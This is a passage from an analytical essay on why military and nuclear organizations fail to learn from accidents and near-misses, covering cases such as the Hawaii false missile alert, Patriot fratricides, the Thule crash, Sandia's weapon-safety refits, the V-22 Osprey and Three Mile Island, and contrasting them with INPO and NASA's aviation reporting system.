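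*Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC, describes how the false alert was sent. The night supervisor decided to run a missile drill during the shift change and told the day supervisor only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing staff and was not in the watch centre when it began. The recording that started the drill included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and the wording of a real alert, "this is not a drill". One warning officer heard only the second phrase. He selected a live alert from a menu that also contained test alerts, and confirmed it at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

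Clearer labels or a better prompt might catch a slip, such as pressing the wrong button. But this officer wrote in his statement that he believed a missile was coming, and someone who believes that will choose the live alert from any menu and confirm it at any prompt. If officials had acted on their first explanation, they would probably have improved the menu and left Hawaii open to the same mistake. McGinnis said that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because nobody else in the room thought the attack was real.

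The FCC could not fully test the officer's account because he refused to be interviewed. FCC attorney James Wiley said investigators could not judge the credibility of the officer's statement, but noted that he had accurately remembered the phrase "this is not a drill" (MPR News, 2018). The state dismissed the officer.

Hawaii's emergency management agency took 13 minutes to correct its false alert on social media and 38 minutes to correct it over the systems that had carried it. Its checklist had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay. According to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, the state's investigation similarly blamed weak management controls and poor software design as well as human factors. The head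 of the agency resigned, so in this case responsibility reached the top of the organization.

### India's accidental launch into Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile flew from India into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. Two days later the Indian government blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, then assured parliament that the missile system was reliable and safe, although the inquiry had barely begun. In August the air force announced that three officers had caused the launch by not following standard procedures, and the government dismissed them.

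India did not publish the inquiry's report, but some details emerged when one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. According to press coverage in 2024, the government argued that the crew knew the missiles' combat connectors were still attached to a junction box and failed to stop the commander of the launch vehicle from committing an unsafe act. Sharma argued that he had been trained in maintenance, not operations.

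Both arguments could be correct. The crew may have broken the rules, and the air force may have given a maintenance officer operational duties without the right training. The public findings do not explain why no safeguard stopped one unsafe act from launching a missile. India also had a commercial interest in the weapon's reputation, as the Philippines had agreed to buy BrahMos missiles that January. No public evidence shows that this influenced the inquiry, but no independent body has published a fuller account. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation and never got one.

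### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) examines several military accidents that were first attributed to the crew and that later inquiries traced back to the software. One set comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the US Army used Patriot missiles to defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed it. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. By Ding's count, these were three of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

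The Patriot Vigilance Project, run by the Army's research laboratory, initially examined whether crews had been disciplined and alert enough. Its researchers then widened the project to cover 20 years of Patriot's development, and in the end they warned against blaming the operators too much. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed poorly. This weakness had already appeared in training exercises.

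The crews did contribute, because they were inexperienced and relied too much on the computer's classifications. But a British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire and little other information to challenge the computer with. Testers had also found that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile designed to home in on radars, but the Army did not teach operators this in training. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they also had better information and enough time to use it.

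### The touch screens of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker east of the Strait of Malacca. Ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, the captain had put the ship's computerized steering system into backup mode. Ding writes that the captain had become used to this mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials. The mode removed built-in safeguards and allowed crew in different parts of the ship to take over the steering. They became confused about which station controlled each propeller's thrust.

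After the collision, the Navy initially blamed the crew and dismissed the ship's top officers. Its investigators reported that the software had performed as it should, which was true in the sense that the code met its specification. The NTSB later concluded that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors" that led to the collision. Sailors told the Navy's investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid changing the rudder by accident, and ignored fault messages because the display was hard to read. The designers had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how people use equipment.

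The sailors' lack of training and acute fatigue also point to causes above the crew. Ships in the western Pacific were understaffed and heavily scheduled, so sailors stood long watches and got little rest. After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in 2019 it announced it would add physical throttles. The Navy did not hold anyone accountable for the original design.

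### Where boards of inquiry look

Ding traces these accidents to the way the Pentagon usually buys software. Officials write the requirements, then a contractor designs, builds and tests the system in that order, a sequence engineers call the waterfall model. Operators often see the system only near the end, when changing the basic design would be slow and expensive. They then receive a system with confusing screens or known faults, along with instructions to work around them.

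Boards of inquiry rarely examine these earlier decisions. According to Ding, military operators usually staff the boards and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. He counted more than 70 mentions of the ship's captain in the Pentagon's 153-page report on the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. He found no mention of RCA, the company that had built the ship's Aegis combat system.

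The Vincennes is a hard case. Its crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might, although the computer's data showed it climbing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, treats this as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's correct answer. That interpretation attributes the main error to the crew.

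But the crew may not have knowingly rejected anything. Aegis had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out themselves during combat by comparing altitudes taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued fiercely for such an indicator in the 1970s. The system may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone and reassigned the old number to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. If so, a sailor who asked for the airliner's altitude by its old number would have received the Navy plane's altitude.

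Ding presents strong evidence that design contributed to these accidents, but he selected only three. He did not compare them with a larger group in which operators were mainly at fault, or with waterfall projects that worked safely, so we cannot tell from his study how often investigators overlook design flaws. His contrasting case is a single success from a 17-day operation, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, in which the US Air Force used a flight-planning program. The developers had worked closely with users from the beginning, and when the program had trouble handling the number of flights, they fixed it within 12 hours. Ding doubts that continual software releases would suit nuclear command and control.

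The wider record supports this. In a 2020 paper on nuclear command systems for the Institute for Security and Technology, Nancy Leveson wrote that when investigators look closely at major losses, such as the Columbia shuttle and Fukushima, they find social and organizational causes at least as important as technical ones. But investigators can also overcorrect. Every large organization has tired staff, tight budgets and imperfect procedures, and a determined investigator can connect some of them to almost any accident, whether or not they were root causes.

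### When discipline is a safeguard

Some operators do break rules that matter. In Schlosser's account of Damascus, the repairman used a ratchet even though new instructions required a torque wrench. Nuclear weapons safety depends heavily on obedience, especially to the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or its critical controls. The Malmstrom officers who rigged their missiles in 1962 so that they could launch without authorization acted deliberately, not because a badly designed screen misled them. If commanders could not punish such conduct, the rules would not protect anyone from a person who decided to ignore them.

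Discipline can also remove someone who is unsuited to a job. The Hawaii warning officer may have nearly made the same mistake at least twice before, according to TheBlaze. If he had, his supervisors should have moved him long before the alert. Keeping him in the job would be a management failure too, but he would still be unsafe to leave in charge of the system.

Even then, removing the person may achieve less than changing the procedure. In an invented example, ten officers share 200 drills a year equally. Nine of them mistake a drill for a real attack once in 1,000 drills, and the tenth does so once in 50. Together they would send a false alert about every 21 months. If the agency replaced the tenth officer with someone as reliable as the others, it could expect one every five years. If it kept him but required a second officer to approve each alert, and the second officer made the same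 mistake one time in ten, it could expect one about every 17 years. Here, requiring a second officer's approval prevents more false alerts than replacing the officer who causes most of them, though the agency could sensibly do both.

### Just culture

Civil aviation has tried to combine discipline with honest reporting through an approach called just culture, which the psychologist James Reason helped to develop in the 1990s. European aviation law has included a definition since 2014. Organizations should not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but should not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A common version distinguishes three kinds of conduct:

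| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A mechanic drops a tool | Support the mechanic and change the tool, the task or the design |
| A risky habit that seems justified | Sailors disable a touch screen that keeps moving the rudder | Explain the risk and remove the reason for the habit |
| Recklessness | An officer knowingly bypasses a launch safeguard | Discipline |

Investigators can apply a substitution test by asking whether another person with the same training, information and time would probably have done the same thing. If so, punishing the operator will not prevent a recurrence, because the next operator will be in the same position. The Patriot crews might well pass this test, but the Hawaiian officer might not, since his colleagues heard the same recording and understood that it was a drill.

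Hindsight can distort this test too, because people who know that a choice ended badly find it harder to imagine making it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that it therefore matters a great deal who draws the line between error and recklessness. In a military unit, that person may be a commander whose own decisions on staffing or training contributed to the accident. An investigator from outside the chain of command would have less personal stake in the finding, but one with the right clearance can be hard to find.

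Blame interferes least with learning when the penalty depends on what a person knew and chose to do, rather than on how much damage followed. A mechanic who drops a socket has made the same error whether it bounces harmlessly or pierces a fuel tank. If mechanics are punished only when the tank is pierced, those whose sockets bounce harmlessly learn to keep quiet, and the organization loses a warning that came without damage. A deliberate breach of the two-person rule, however, deserves discipline even if no damage follows.

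It also helps to separate the search for causes from the decision about punishment, and to apply the same standard at every level. A designer who made a reasonable choice with the information available in 1975 made an honest error, as an operator might. An official who knew that a weapon could not reliably recognize friendly aircraft, and sent it to war without telling the crews, is harder to excuse.

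## Why do known causes go uncorrected?

Investigators can find the root cause of a failure without anyone removing it. In such cases, officials noticed, reported and investigated the problem but did not correct it, even though they had a written warning, often with a proposed remedy and its cost. Sandia's safety engineers, by contrast, could not act on accident reports that nobody had shown them.

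### Who pays and who gains

Much of the explanation is the self-interest of units and services, which Sagan called parochial interests. The simplest of these is money. A safety upgrade uses funds that could have bought new weapons or training, and no officer wins promotion for an accident that does not happen.

The organization that pays for a safety fix is often not the one that gains most from it. In an invented example, a $400 million refit would remove a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the country $100 billion. The country's expected saving is $1 billion, which is more than the refit costs. But the air force would lose only about $1 billion in aircraft and buildings in such an accident, so its own expected saving is $10 million. Its generals could resist the refit without being callous if they judged it by their own budget.

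Sometimes the root cause is the mission. If bomber crashes involve nuclear weapons because the bombers carry them every day, the surest correction is to stop carrying them. But an organization whose purpose is to fly those bombers will usually prefer a smaller change.

### Palomares and Thule

From about 1960, SAC kept some nuclear-armed B-52s in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy every bomber on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* says SAC flew as many as 75 of these flights a day during the Cuban missile crisis. On 17 January 1966, one of the bombers collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium.

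The case for the flights was already weakening. According to an online history of the Thule crash at doc.surf, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed cutting them in 1966 because the new warning radars were working, missiles had made the bombers redundant, and it would save $123 million a year. SAC and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day. The United States also stopped flying the bombs over Spain.

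These changes reduced the danger without removing its cause. SAC cut its daily flights from about twelve bombers to four, which would have prevented two-thirds of future crashes if every flight carried the same risk. One of the four remaining bombers circled above the radar at Thule. If SAC lost contact with the radar, the bomber's crew could report whether the cause was an attack or only a communications fault. SAC did not tell civilian officials in Washington about this assignment.

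On 21 January 1968, fire broke out in the cabin of the bomber watching Thule. The crew bailed out, one of them died, and the aircraft crashed onto the sea ice near the base. The conventional explosives in all four of its nuclear bombs detonated. Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official, thought a nuclear explosion there would have brought the country "very close to the edge of nuclear war by accident". Such an explosion might have knocked out the radar, as a Soviet first strike would, and so caused the kind of false warning the flight was meant to guard against.

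The next day SAC ordered nuclear weapons off the alert flights, according to Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*. Palomares had already shown that a bomber could crash and scatter plutonium, so the second crash added little technical knowledge. But it came less than 48 hours before a general election in Denmark, which governed Greenland and officially barred nuclear weapons from its territory. The American embassy urged Washington to stress that the bomber had been "diverted" to Thule. This became the official story, although it was untrue. A second such accident in two years also made it harder to call the first one bad luck. McNamara had made the main arguments in 1966, and the second crash probably mattered because it weakened the people who had resisted them.

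Of the 32 serious accidents on the Pentagon's list, 31 had happened by the end of 1968. Many had nothing to do with airborne alert, so ending it can't fully explain the decline. Still, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, recorded no accidental release of plutonium from an American weapon after the flights stopped. SAC still kept armed bombers waiting on runways, and the dispute over their older bombs lasted longer.

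### What fire does to a bomb's wiring

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Drell wrote that in one of them, only a single switch that stayed off prevented a full nuclear explosion. Charlie Burks, a former Sandia engineer, said that the same kind of switch had moved by accident in more than thirty other incidents.

After the Thule crash, the Pentagon official Carl Walske helped set stricter limits. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation could be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. It was often unclear whether the "one in a million" in earlier requirements meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Sandia's Bill Stevens pointed out that a one-in-a-million risk for each of 10,000 weapons would mean about a one-in-a-hundred chance for the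 country.

Stan Spray led a group at Sandia that burned, crushed and baked weapon parts to see how they failed. Engineers had assumed that damage would make a bomb safer by breaking its circuits, but the group found that a charred fibreglass circuit board could conduct electricity. The solder in a heat-sensitive fuse was supposed to melt and cut off the current, but it could flow back and reconnect the wires, so nobody could predict what an older bomb would do in a fire.

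In 1972 Sandia developed a solution called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, or ENDS. It works in three steps:

- A barrier encloses the parts that fire the bomb and keeps out stray electricity.
- Two switches, called strong links, are the only way through the barrier. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the operator, unlike anything that would occur by chance. The other closes when it senses the motion of a real flight to a target.
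- A weak link inside the barrier is a part that the bomb needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor. It fails at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire disables the bomb before it can defeat the switches.

Tests indicated that each strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two links fail independently, they meet Walske's limit of one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). But if even one accident in 100,000 damaged both links together, the total risk would be about eleven times the limit. The weak link is meant to protect against the extreme heat or crushing most likely to damage both.

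ENDS does not stop the conventional explosive from detonating and scattering plutonium. To reduce that risk, Sandia and Los Alamos recommended a less sensitive explosive. According to the House Armed Services Committee report, ordinary explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, and the insensitive kind at 1,200 or more. The insensitive explosive has only two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it has to be heavier or less powerful.

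### Sixteen years of briefings

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973. He argued that nobody could presume the older bombs were safe any longer, though he did not claim they were unsafe. Schlosser's *Command and Control* describes how he and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took this argument to Sandia's own managers in February 1974, before anyone had asked the armed services for anything. Some managers objected that a refit would imply the laboratory had been wrong for years, and that it would use up research money.

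In April they briefed Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for building nuclear weapons. He did nothing, so later that year Fowler put the warning in a letter, which Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* appears to reproduce. The letter urged the government to refit or retire many of the bombs and missiles that aircraft carried. Peurifoy recalled "fireworks" in Washington because officials could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the problem. Don Cotter, a senior official who had once worked at Sandia, asked, "Who do you guys think you are?"

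The government commissioned studies. From 1975 Spray took burned circuit boards to briefings, and by 1990 the engineers had briefed about 5,000 people, most of them at Sandia. The Defense Nuclear Agency argued that refits would probably reduce the money available for future weapons. Refitting the Air Force's two most common bombs would cost $360 million, according to one official estimate. Peurifoy noted that the Air Force would support new safety devices as long as they did not require changes to existing aircraft, extra work for crews or Air Force money.

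The services also had a more technical reason for caution. In the 1960s a safety mechanism in the W47, a warhead for submarine missiles, failed so badly that there was "almost zero confidence" the warhead would work, and the Navy had to replace all of them. An officer who remembered this could reasonably ask for proof that a new safety device would not disable the weapon.

In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to refit the Mark 28, a bomb SAC used widely, provided that the cost did not interfere with buying new weapons. Work began in 1984, stopped a year later when the money ran out, and resumed in 1988. In September 1980, before the work began, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told senators in 1988 that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have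 been worse than Chernobyl. In the early 1980s SAC made useful local fixes, improving its firefighting and changing how crews practised starting engines, but the old wiring stayed in the bombs.

The engineers had much more success with new weapons, where adding a safety device did not interfere with anyone's existing plans. Peurifoy refused to approve any new design without the safety devices, and the first bomb with ENDS entered service in 1977. When SAC accepted coded locks on its bombs, he quietly had a generator for the safety signal added to the new cockpit control boxes.

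Opponents also argued that replacements for the old bombs were on the way. If a bomb has three years left in service and a refit takes two, the refit makes it safer for one year. That can be a good reason to wait, but officials could make the same argument every year. Some of the weapons in Fowler's letter stayed on alert for almost sixteen more years.

### The 1990 Drell panel

In 1988 a review under Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, singled out the SRAM-A, a short-range missile whose warhead lacked ENDS. SAC still had about a thousand on its alert bombers. Moe briefed military and civilian officials, but little happened. Then Peurifoy reached Senator Glenn, who took the matter to James Watkins, the energy secretary. In May 1990 The Washington Post reported the dangers, and in June the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, took the SRAM-A off alert. According to a tribute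 to Peurifoy published by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), removing the last weapons he considered unsafe took, among other things, two scientific reviews and "one journalist's expose."

That December, Drell and two other physicists reported to Congress that only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had ENDS and only 25 percent had the insensitive explosive. They were concerned that serious issues "known for at least a decade remained unattended". Recent three-dimensional computer simulations had shown that certain warheads were riskier than anyone had thought, but this does not excuse the delay in fixing the wiring, a danger Sandia had explained in 1974.

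The panel attributed the delay partly to the makeup of the groups that reviewed weapon safety. The service that would use a weapon chaired these groups, and most of their members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. An officer who held up a weapon could damage his career. On another safety committee, some members outranked the chair, a one-star admiral. The panel recommended "red teams" of people who had not worked on the weapon and could take a dispute directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. It also wanted officials to demand proof that a weapon was safe, instead of accepting a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

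Much of the insider account comes from Peurifoy and his allies, who had reason to present their opponents unfavourably. But government reviews in 1985, 1988 and 1990 supported their main complaint. The 1985 group found it "distressing" that engineers had identified the remedies in 1973 but nobody had begun to modify weapons until 1984.

### From Minot to the 2014 reviews

Several people should have checked the weapons before the Air Force accidentally flew nuclear missiles from Minot in August 2007, but Sagan wrote in The American Scholar that each assumed someone else would. He added that in an emergency the pilots would not have followed the procedures for nuclear weapons, because they did not know they were carrying any.

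In March 2008 the Pentagon disclosed another mistake. Taiwan had ordered helicopter batteries in 2006 and received four fuze assemblies for Minuteman nuclear missiles, and regular stock checks had not revealed the error. Admiral Kirkland Donald investigated and linked both incidents to a long decline in the Air Force's nuclear standards. The defense secretary, Robert Gates, removed the service's civilian head and its top general.

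Gates then asked James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary, to lead a broader review. That September, Schlesinger's task force reported a dramatic decline in the Air Force's commitment to its nuclear mission. After the Cold War, the service had abolished SAC and divided its bombers and missiles among commands with other priorities. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then took much of the attention and money. In 2009 the Air Force brought the nuclear bombers and missiles back together under Global Strike Command.

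Five years later, investigators implicated more than 90 officers in the exam cheating at Malmstrom. Hagel ordered an internal and an independent review of the nuclear forces, and some of the findings repeated earlier ones. The independent reviewers did not hear about the damaged missile in Colorado.

| Subject | Inquiries in 2008 | Reviews in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders | Had let the nuclear mission slip | Had not given it sustained attention |
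| Careers | Nuclear work had lost status and expertise | Nuclear work still offered too few chances of promotion |
| Money | Too little investment | Ageing equipment; three missile bases shared one set of tools for attaching warheads |
| Inspections | Too weak to catch falling standards | So exacting that crews concentrated on passing them |

The 2008 reforms put a single command in charge of the force, and no similar flight has come to light since Minot. Tougher inspections seem to have solved one problem, but they also increased the pressure for perfect scores. General Larry Welch, who co-led the independent review in 2014, had also led an inquiry after the Minot flight. His role in both may explain some of the similarity between their findings, although it could hardly explain the missing tools.

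A finding such as "lack of sustained attention" is difficult to correct because nobody can say when the work is finished. The tool shortage was easier to fix. Bases had been sending a single set to each other by FedEx, and the Pentagon bought more. A commander at a missile base could do little about promotion and investment, which depended on choices across the whole Air Force, where the nuclear mission competed with fighters and current wars. Hagel set up a group of senior officials to track the new recommendations and had analysts check whether the changes were having any effect.

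### The V-22 Osprey

The same problem appears in the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with no nuclear role that takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. Four Osprey crashes since 2022 have killed 20 American service members. The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which oversees the aircraft's airworthiness, and GAO both published reviews on 12 December 2025.

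According to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025), the Naval Air Systems Command found that the Osprey's program office had "actively identified risks" but had not acted on them promptly. Seven of the 12 most serious accidents in four years involved part failures, and the office already had those risks in its database. Complete fixes for the gearboxes that drive the rotors will take until 2034. Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had included no way to track whether anyone carried out their recommendations.

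The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported from the review that six unresolved risks, all classed as potentially catastrophic but unlikely, had led to 74 events in flight. Three were catastrophic, and the other 71 were near-misses that gave the program more evidence about faults it already knew of.

GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted 28 unresolved risks specific to the aircraft, with a median age of about nine years. In testimony to Congress, also titled *Osprey Aircraft*, Moldafsky (2026) listed the reasons officials gave, including difficult engineering, shifting funding priorities, and the problem of fitting upgrades across three services with different fleets. The Marine Corps has 348 Ospreys, the Air Force 52 and the Navy 29. The Air Force, with only an eighth of the aircraft, had the worst rate of serious accidents in 2023 and 2024, at about 89 per 100,000 flight hours compared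 with 14 for the Marines.

Poor communication also played a part. Investigators of a crash off Japan in November 2023, which killed eight people, found that the program office had not shared its earlier findings about gearbox risks. The units flying the aircraft therefore lacked some of the information they needed to change their procedures.

In *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, Laird (2025) gave a more favorable account than GAO, arguing that the Osprey's long-run accident record is near the middle for US military aircraft, and that thin resources and declining training are raising accident rates in many fleets. The comparison depends on the measure, since GAO included accidents that caused as little as $600,000 of damage, and a few accidents can considerably change the rate of a 52-aircraft fleet. But even an average accident rate would not explain why known risks went unresolved for nine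 years.

NAVAIR (2025) reaffirmed that the Osprey is airworthy under existing controls and said that the services were carrying out 32 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed all five as open in July 2026. In September NAVAIR ordered 73 more kits that monitor gearbox vibration, according to Shephard's *V-22 Osprey safety upgrade moves towards wider fleet installation*. The kits should help crews catch a failing gearbox in time while they wait for a better one.

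### When delay is a reasonable choice

Some delays reflect real trade-offs. In 1983 the Navy chose ordinary explosive for the W88, a warhead for its new Trident missile. Using insensitive explosive would have meant slightly less powerful warheads, fewer warheads per missile (seven instead of eight), or about 10 percent less range. Shorter range would have confined the submarines to a smaller area, where an enemy might find them more easily. The Navy also judged the safety benefit minor because it handled the missiles in isolated places.

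The Drell panel asked the government to reconsider this choice because the Cold War was ending, without saying that the choice had been wrong in 1983. It also pointed to one cheap precaution, which was to load the missile before attaching the warheads so that a loading accident could not set them off. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Cheney defended the W88 as "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed". The W88 stayed in service with the original type of explosive.

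Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, argued that retiring older weapons was already making the stockpile safer and that no redesign was justified. He warned that pursuing perfect safety would guarantee large budgets without clear results. Weapons laboratories have parochial interests too, and a redesign would have brought them work. Peurifoy himself later complained that managers of the weapons program seemed to think their job was to increase its budget.

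Correcting a fault can also create new risks. After the crash off Japan, the services grounded all their Ospreys for more than three months. Grounding protects crews from a faulty part but gives them less practice, and Moldafsky testified that a shortage of available aircraft had already limited training and raised safety risks. A commander who spreads a refit over several years may be weighing the risk from the faulty part against the risk from lost training.

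A real trade-off should leave a record of who accepted the risk, what they got in return and when they would review it. The W88 decision meets this standard fairly well, but the decisions about the older bombs mostly do not, because officials kept ordering studies while the weapons stayed on alert. Taking them off alert would have reduced SAC's readiness, which mattered more in 1974 than in 1990. But officials could have done so at any time, and Cheney did not need a new safety device when he finally took the SRAM-A off alert.

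## When have nuclear and military organizations learned well?

Some organizations have learned a great deal from near-misses, although often only after ignoring one had led to disaster. In the 1970s, American nuclear power companies and civil aviation both set up ways to share reports of near-misses, and nuclear weapons designers began to adopt safety standards that still apply. The US Navy's submarine safety program is another example, since no submarine certified under it has sunk. Anyone pessimistic about organizational learning has to explain these cases, which differ in who felt safe to report, who investigated and who could force a correction.

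### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as designed but then failed to close, letting cooling water escape. Derivan, the shift supervisor, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania 18 months later.

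The operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. Because the open valve was at the top of this tank, the level rose even as the reactor lost water. Apparently thinking the system was too full, they cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve, which stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, so its fuel gave off little heat, and the event did no serious harm.

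Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, neither told other plants what their operators should do. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered and damaged the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility also saw the danger. All three understood the problem more than a year before the accident, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

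On 28 March 1979 a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, water escaped for over two hours, and part of the core melted. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

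At Davis-Besse, people noticed, reported and investigated the valve failure, but nobody had the job of passing the lesson on. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, note that this kind of valve had failed eleven other times, and that the industry treated learning from other plants as a peripheral activity.

### What INPO changed

In 1979 the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to spread such lessons. Plant operators fund it, and its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy. INPO circulates operating experience, evaluates plants and rates them. The ratings stay within the industry so that criticism can be frank, while incidents and performance results are public.

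INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, as the NRC can, but insurers use its ratings to set premiums, according to Blandford and May. Each company also has a reason to care about the others' safety, because a serious accident at one plant would threaten them all.

The international equivalent, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded after Chernobyl, is weaker because it mostly shares information and has little authority or financial leverage. In December 1999 a storm flooded the Le Blayais plant in France, cut most of its power supplies and disabled some of its safety pumps. France reviewed its flood defences and improved them at an estimated cost of €110 million, but it is unclear what other countries learned. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup power equipment at Fukushima, although the Japanese regulator had warned the plant's owner to protect that equipment better.

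Blandford and May consider INPO extraordinarily effective but give no figures for its effect. The accident record gives their view some support. American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and have run for more than 4,500 since without a comparable accident. If the risk had stayed the same throughout, the chance of the only such accident falling in the early period would have been less than one in ten. The plants probably did become safer, but the NRC also changed its rules after 1979, so it is impossible to tell from this record how much INPO contributed.

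Davis-Besse later also became an example of INPO's limits. In 2002 workers there discovered that corrosion had made a football-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. In places it had gone through six inches of steel, leaving only a lining three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the pressure. There had been earlier signs, but the company had probably put production first. Prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor over the concealment of evidence from the NRC. INPO had missed the problem too, and because it relies on cooperation, it is poorly placed to find faults that a plant hides.

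Cost also affected whether organizations applied a lesson. Blandford and May found that the industry more often adopted changes that also made plants run efficiently, such as standard procedures, than changes such as flood defences, which cost money at once to prevent a disaster that might never happen. The armed services delayed refitting their older nuclear weapons for much the same reason.

### The approach to Dulles

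In October 1974 an airline crew (from United, according to NASA) approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance and descended too early to 1,800 feet, over hills where the chart gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet. They narrowly missed the high ground, landed, checked the chart and realized their mistake.

The crew reported the event because a program United had begun that January let pilots report anonymously and without punishment. United's investigators contacted the Dulles control tower and understood that controllers would clear later flights closer to the airport and usually watch them on radar. They also showed the chart to several other United pilots, who all read it correctly. According to the NTSB's accident report, the airline therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, though it warned its own crews. *Secret is safe*, published by the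 pilots' association AOPA, says United had reported the incident but the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

About six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach. The captain noticed the figure of 3,400 feet but decided that the clearance allowed him to go lower. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain in cloud, killing all 92 people aboard.

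The Air Force had questioned the ambiguous rules in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA itself warned the FAA that the confusion over clearances was potentially disastrous. That December the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against the confusion and promised to put the instruction in their handbooks. It cancelled the notice less than six months later, and pilots and controllers still disagreed about the rules in 1974. The NTSB listed the FAA's slowness to resolve the confusion as a contributing cause.

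After the crash, the FAA quickly changed the rules for clearances and required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* credits this device and its successor with helping to cut such crashes from one in every three million flights to less than one in 20 million. The NTSB could only recommend changes, but the FAA could impose them on every airline.

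### How a report moves through the system

The crash also led the FAA to set up a national reporting program in 1975. It failed almost at once. Its later director told General Aviation News (2012) that not one report came in, while Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes a light flow. Either way, few pilots wanted to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and handles a report as follows:

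1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event on a form. A separate strip carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff check for crimes and accidents, and send any such reports to the authorities with the names included. They also look for urgent hazards, which they pass on quickly without names.
3. An analyst with aviation experience studies the report and may call the reporter to ask for more detail.
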